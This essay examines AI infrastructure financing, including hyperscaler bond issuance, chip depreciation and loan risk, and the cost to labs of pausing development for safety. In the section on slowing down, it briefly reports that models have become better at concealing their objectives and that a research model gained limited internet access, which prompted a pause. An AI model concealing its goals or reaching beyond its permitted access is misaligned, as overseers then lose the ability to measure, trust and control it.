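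The Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate bonds. The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion. These commitments include leases that have not started and guarantees to special purpose vehicles, which make it hard for outsiders to tell how much a company might have to pay.

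The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank is partly concerned about investors with no direct stake in AI. For example, large losses on shares could force funds that had borrowed heavily to sell government bonds, which would raise governments' borrowing costs.

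Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November and then recovered part of it. The Bank has found only limited effects on other markets so far. But the investor Steve Eisman told reporters that if either OpenAI or Anthropic struggled to meet its commitments, the consequences could spread through the whole supply chain. He also said that trouble with AI investment would very likely push the United States into recession.

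AI investment is large enough that a fall in it could plausibly hurt the American economy. Research & Development World reports that Goldman Sachs expects about $7.6 trillion of AI capital expenditure from 2026 to 2031, which averages roughly 4 percent of current American output a year. But some of that spending will happen in other countries, and the United States imports much of the equipment, so American output would fall by less than the drop in spending.

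### How long do chips keep their value?

If a borrower defaults, the lender's losses depend on what the chips are still worth. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen give physical and economic evidence that chips have a useful life of only one to three years. An unnamed Google engineer said that chips running at 60 to 70 percent utilisation survive one or two years, and three at most. Kshirsagar and Chen also estimate that generating a token on an H100 costs about five times as much as on the newer GB200.

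H100 rental prices have risen since 2024, to $2.74 an hour in October 2026, which suggests that most chips last longer than three years. Otherwise, the older H100s would already be gone.

Those prices come from a shortage, however. A customer who can't get a new chip will pay well for an old one, and that premium would disappear if supply caught up. There were some hints of this by early December, when a headline in The Information mentioned unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Rental prices in 2026 are good evidence that old chips still work and have uses, but much weaker evidence of what a lender could sell them for after a large lab failed.

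The two sides also mean different things by "useful life". An owner will keep a chip running as long as the rent exceeds the running cost. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $0.9 billion a year to run, which works out to about 13 cents an hour for an H100 and its share of the server. The rent could fall 95 percent from $2.74 an hour before the owner had a reason to switch the chip off, but the owner would stop earning enough to repay a loan long before that.

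The $34.5 billion chip financing for Anthropic shows how much the rate at which chips lose value matters. The table assumes that the whole loan starts at once, carries 6 percent interest and is repaid in five equal yearly payments. In one case, the racks lose 23 percent of their value each year, in line with the usual 30 percent annual improvement in chip performance per dollar. In the other, they lose half their value each year.

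| Years since the start | Debt remaining | Racks' value, falling 23% a year | Racks' value, falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28.4 billion | $26.5 billion | $17.3 billion |
| 2 | $21.9 billion | $20.4 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 3 | $15.0 billion | $15.7 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 4 | $7.7 billion | $12.1 billion | $2.2 billion |

With the slower decline, a default would never leave lenders more than about $2 billion short, and the junior lenders could absorb that. With the faster decline, the gap after two years would be $13 billion, and Broadcom would bear most of it. The faster decline is the better guide to a guarantor's risk, because a default is most likely when demand for AI is weak and many chips are for sale.

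### Training on chips already installed

The data centres would survive a financial collapse. A site costs far less to run than to build, so whoever ended up owning it would want to keep it running for any customer who covered the operating costs. The original investors could lose most of their money while the chips stayed in use.

Training could even become cheaper. If a glut pushed the price of an H100-hour from $2.60 down to 50 cents, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $35 million instead of $180 million. A surviving lab, or a new one that had hired a failed lab's researchers, could run far more experiments per dollar.

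Kshirsagar and Chen doubt that newcomers would benefit for long. After the telecoms bust of 2001, new companies bought fibre-optic cable very cheaply and could use it for decades. AI chips wear out or become outdated much sooner, so cheap ones would give a newcomer only a temporary advantage. Still, two or three years is a long time in AI, and the buildings and grid connections would last much longer than the chips.

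A shortfall would therefore slow the growth of compute much more than it would reduce the amount already in use. Labs would go without the larger data centres they had planned for later years and lose some researchers they could no longer pay. Progress that depended on either would slow, but work on better methods could continue on existing hardware.

### Can a lab afford to slow down for safety?

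A lab may want to slow down even when sales are good. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their safety harder to measure. According to 吕, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment that AI might soon double the pace of progress compared with 2018 to 2024, which is a threshold in its safety policy. It had not concluded that any existing model had reached that threshold.

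Short pauses seem to waste little computing power. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, researchers on other projects took over most of the freed chips. Only about 9 percent of the chips that had been doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models sat idle.

OpenAI went further, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. If OpenAI spends $50 billion a year on compute and half goes to R&D, leaving all its R&D chips idle for those eleven days would have wasted about $750 million. The true cost was probably much lower, since the pause covered only some models. Even $750 million is less than 2 percent of the cash OpenAI expected to use that year.

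Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that boards ask their finance chiefs to model a longer delay, of 90 days, before approving a launch, including which compute bills would continue. Nearly all of Anthropic's would continue. Its commitments are about $17 billion a quarter, so if revenue stayed flat for one quarter, it would lose about $6 billion. It has enough money to cover that loss many times over.

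The lost growth would cost more than the idle chips. Suppose Anthropic would otherwise grow 25 percent a quarter, but a 90-day delay keeps sales flat for one quarter. Its revenue for the year would be $98 billion instead of $122 billion, and compute would take 71 percent of it instead of 57 percent. Anthropic would still roughly break even. If growth stopped for a year, Anthropic would lose about $25 billion and enter the more expensive years after 2027 with much less revenue than planned.

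All of this assumes that customers wait. If rivals kept releasing better models, a lab that slowed down alone would lose some customers while its compute bills stayed the same, so fixed payments make slowing down alone especially costly. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't do so. In his reading, it will accept outside evaluators inside the company unilaterally, but wants any deliberate slowing of frontier development to apply across the industry. In June, Anthropic had written that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause such development, according to Research & Development World.

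Anthropic's legal form permits it to give up profit. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. But Sharma points out that the chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. He wants companies to settle in advance who can order a pause, who can override it and how the company would pay for the pause. Planning the funding seems the most practical of these steps, because a board will more readily approve a delay that the company has already budgeted for.

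### Selling the idle chips

Compute contracts may not prevent a lab from pausing training, because it can use the chips to serve customers instead. At the earlier figures, an H100-hour that costs $2.60 to rent brings in about $8.70 of sales, so a lab with customers waiting could make more money during a pause than before it.

Anthropic would have many chips to move. By Kahn's figures, it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion to serve customers. The other $6.5 billion or so, nearly three quarters of the total, presumably went mostly to R&D. Kahn puts R&D compute at $9.7 billion, but that is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs. These figures imply that R&D compute took about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, well above the 27 cents suggested by a gross margin of 70 percent.

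If all the chips that had stopped doing other work began serving customers, Anthropic could handle about 3.7 times as much usage. Customers are unlikely to have wanted that much at existing prices. If they wanted 30 percent more than Anthropic could serve, meeting that demand would take only about 11 percent of those chips. The extra sales would bring in about $5 billion a quarter, covering most of the $6 billion loss from a quarter of flat revenue. Anthropic would have to find other uses for the remaining chips, such as safety research, cheaper subscriptions or renting them to other companies where its contracts allow it.

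The objection is strongest for a lab that pauses alone when chips are scarce. Such a lab can sell or rent out its spare capacity at a good price, though it risks losing customers to rivals with newer models. If every lab paused, none would lose customers that way, but all would try to sell their training capacity at once. Prices would fall, and the labs would still owe their suppliers what they had agreed to pay when compute was scarce.
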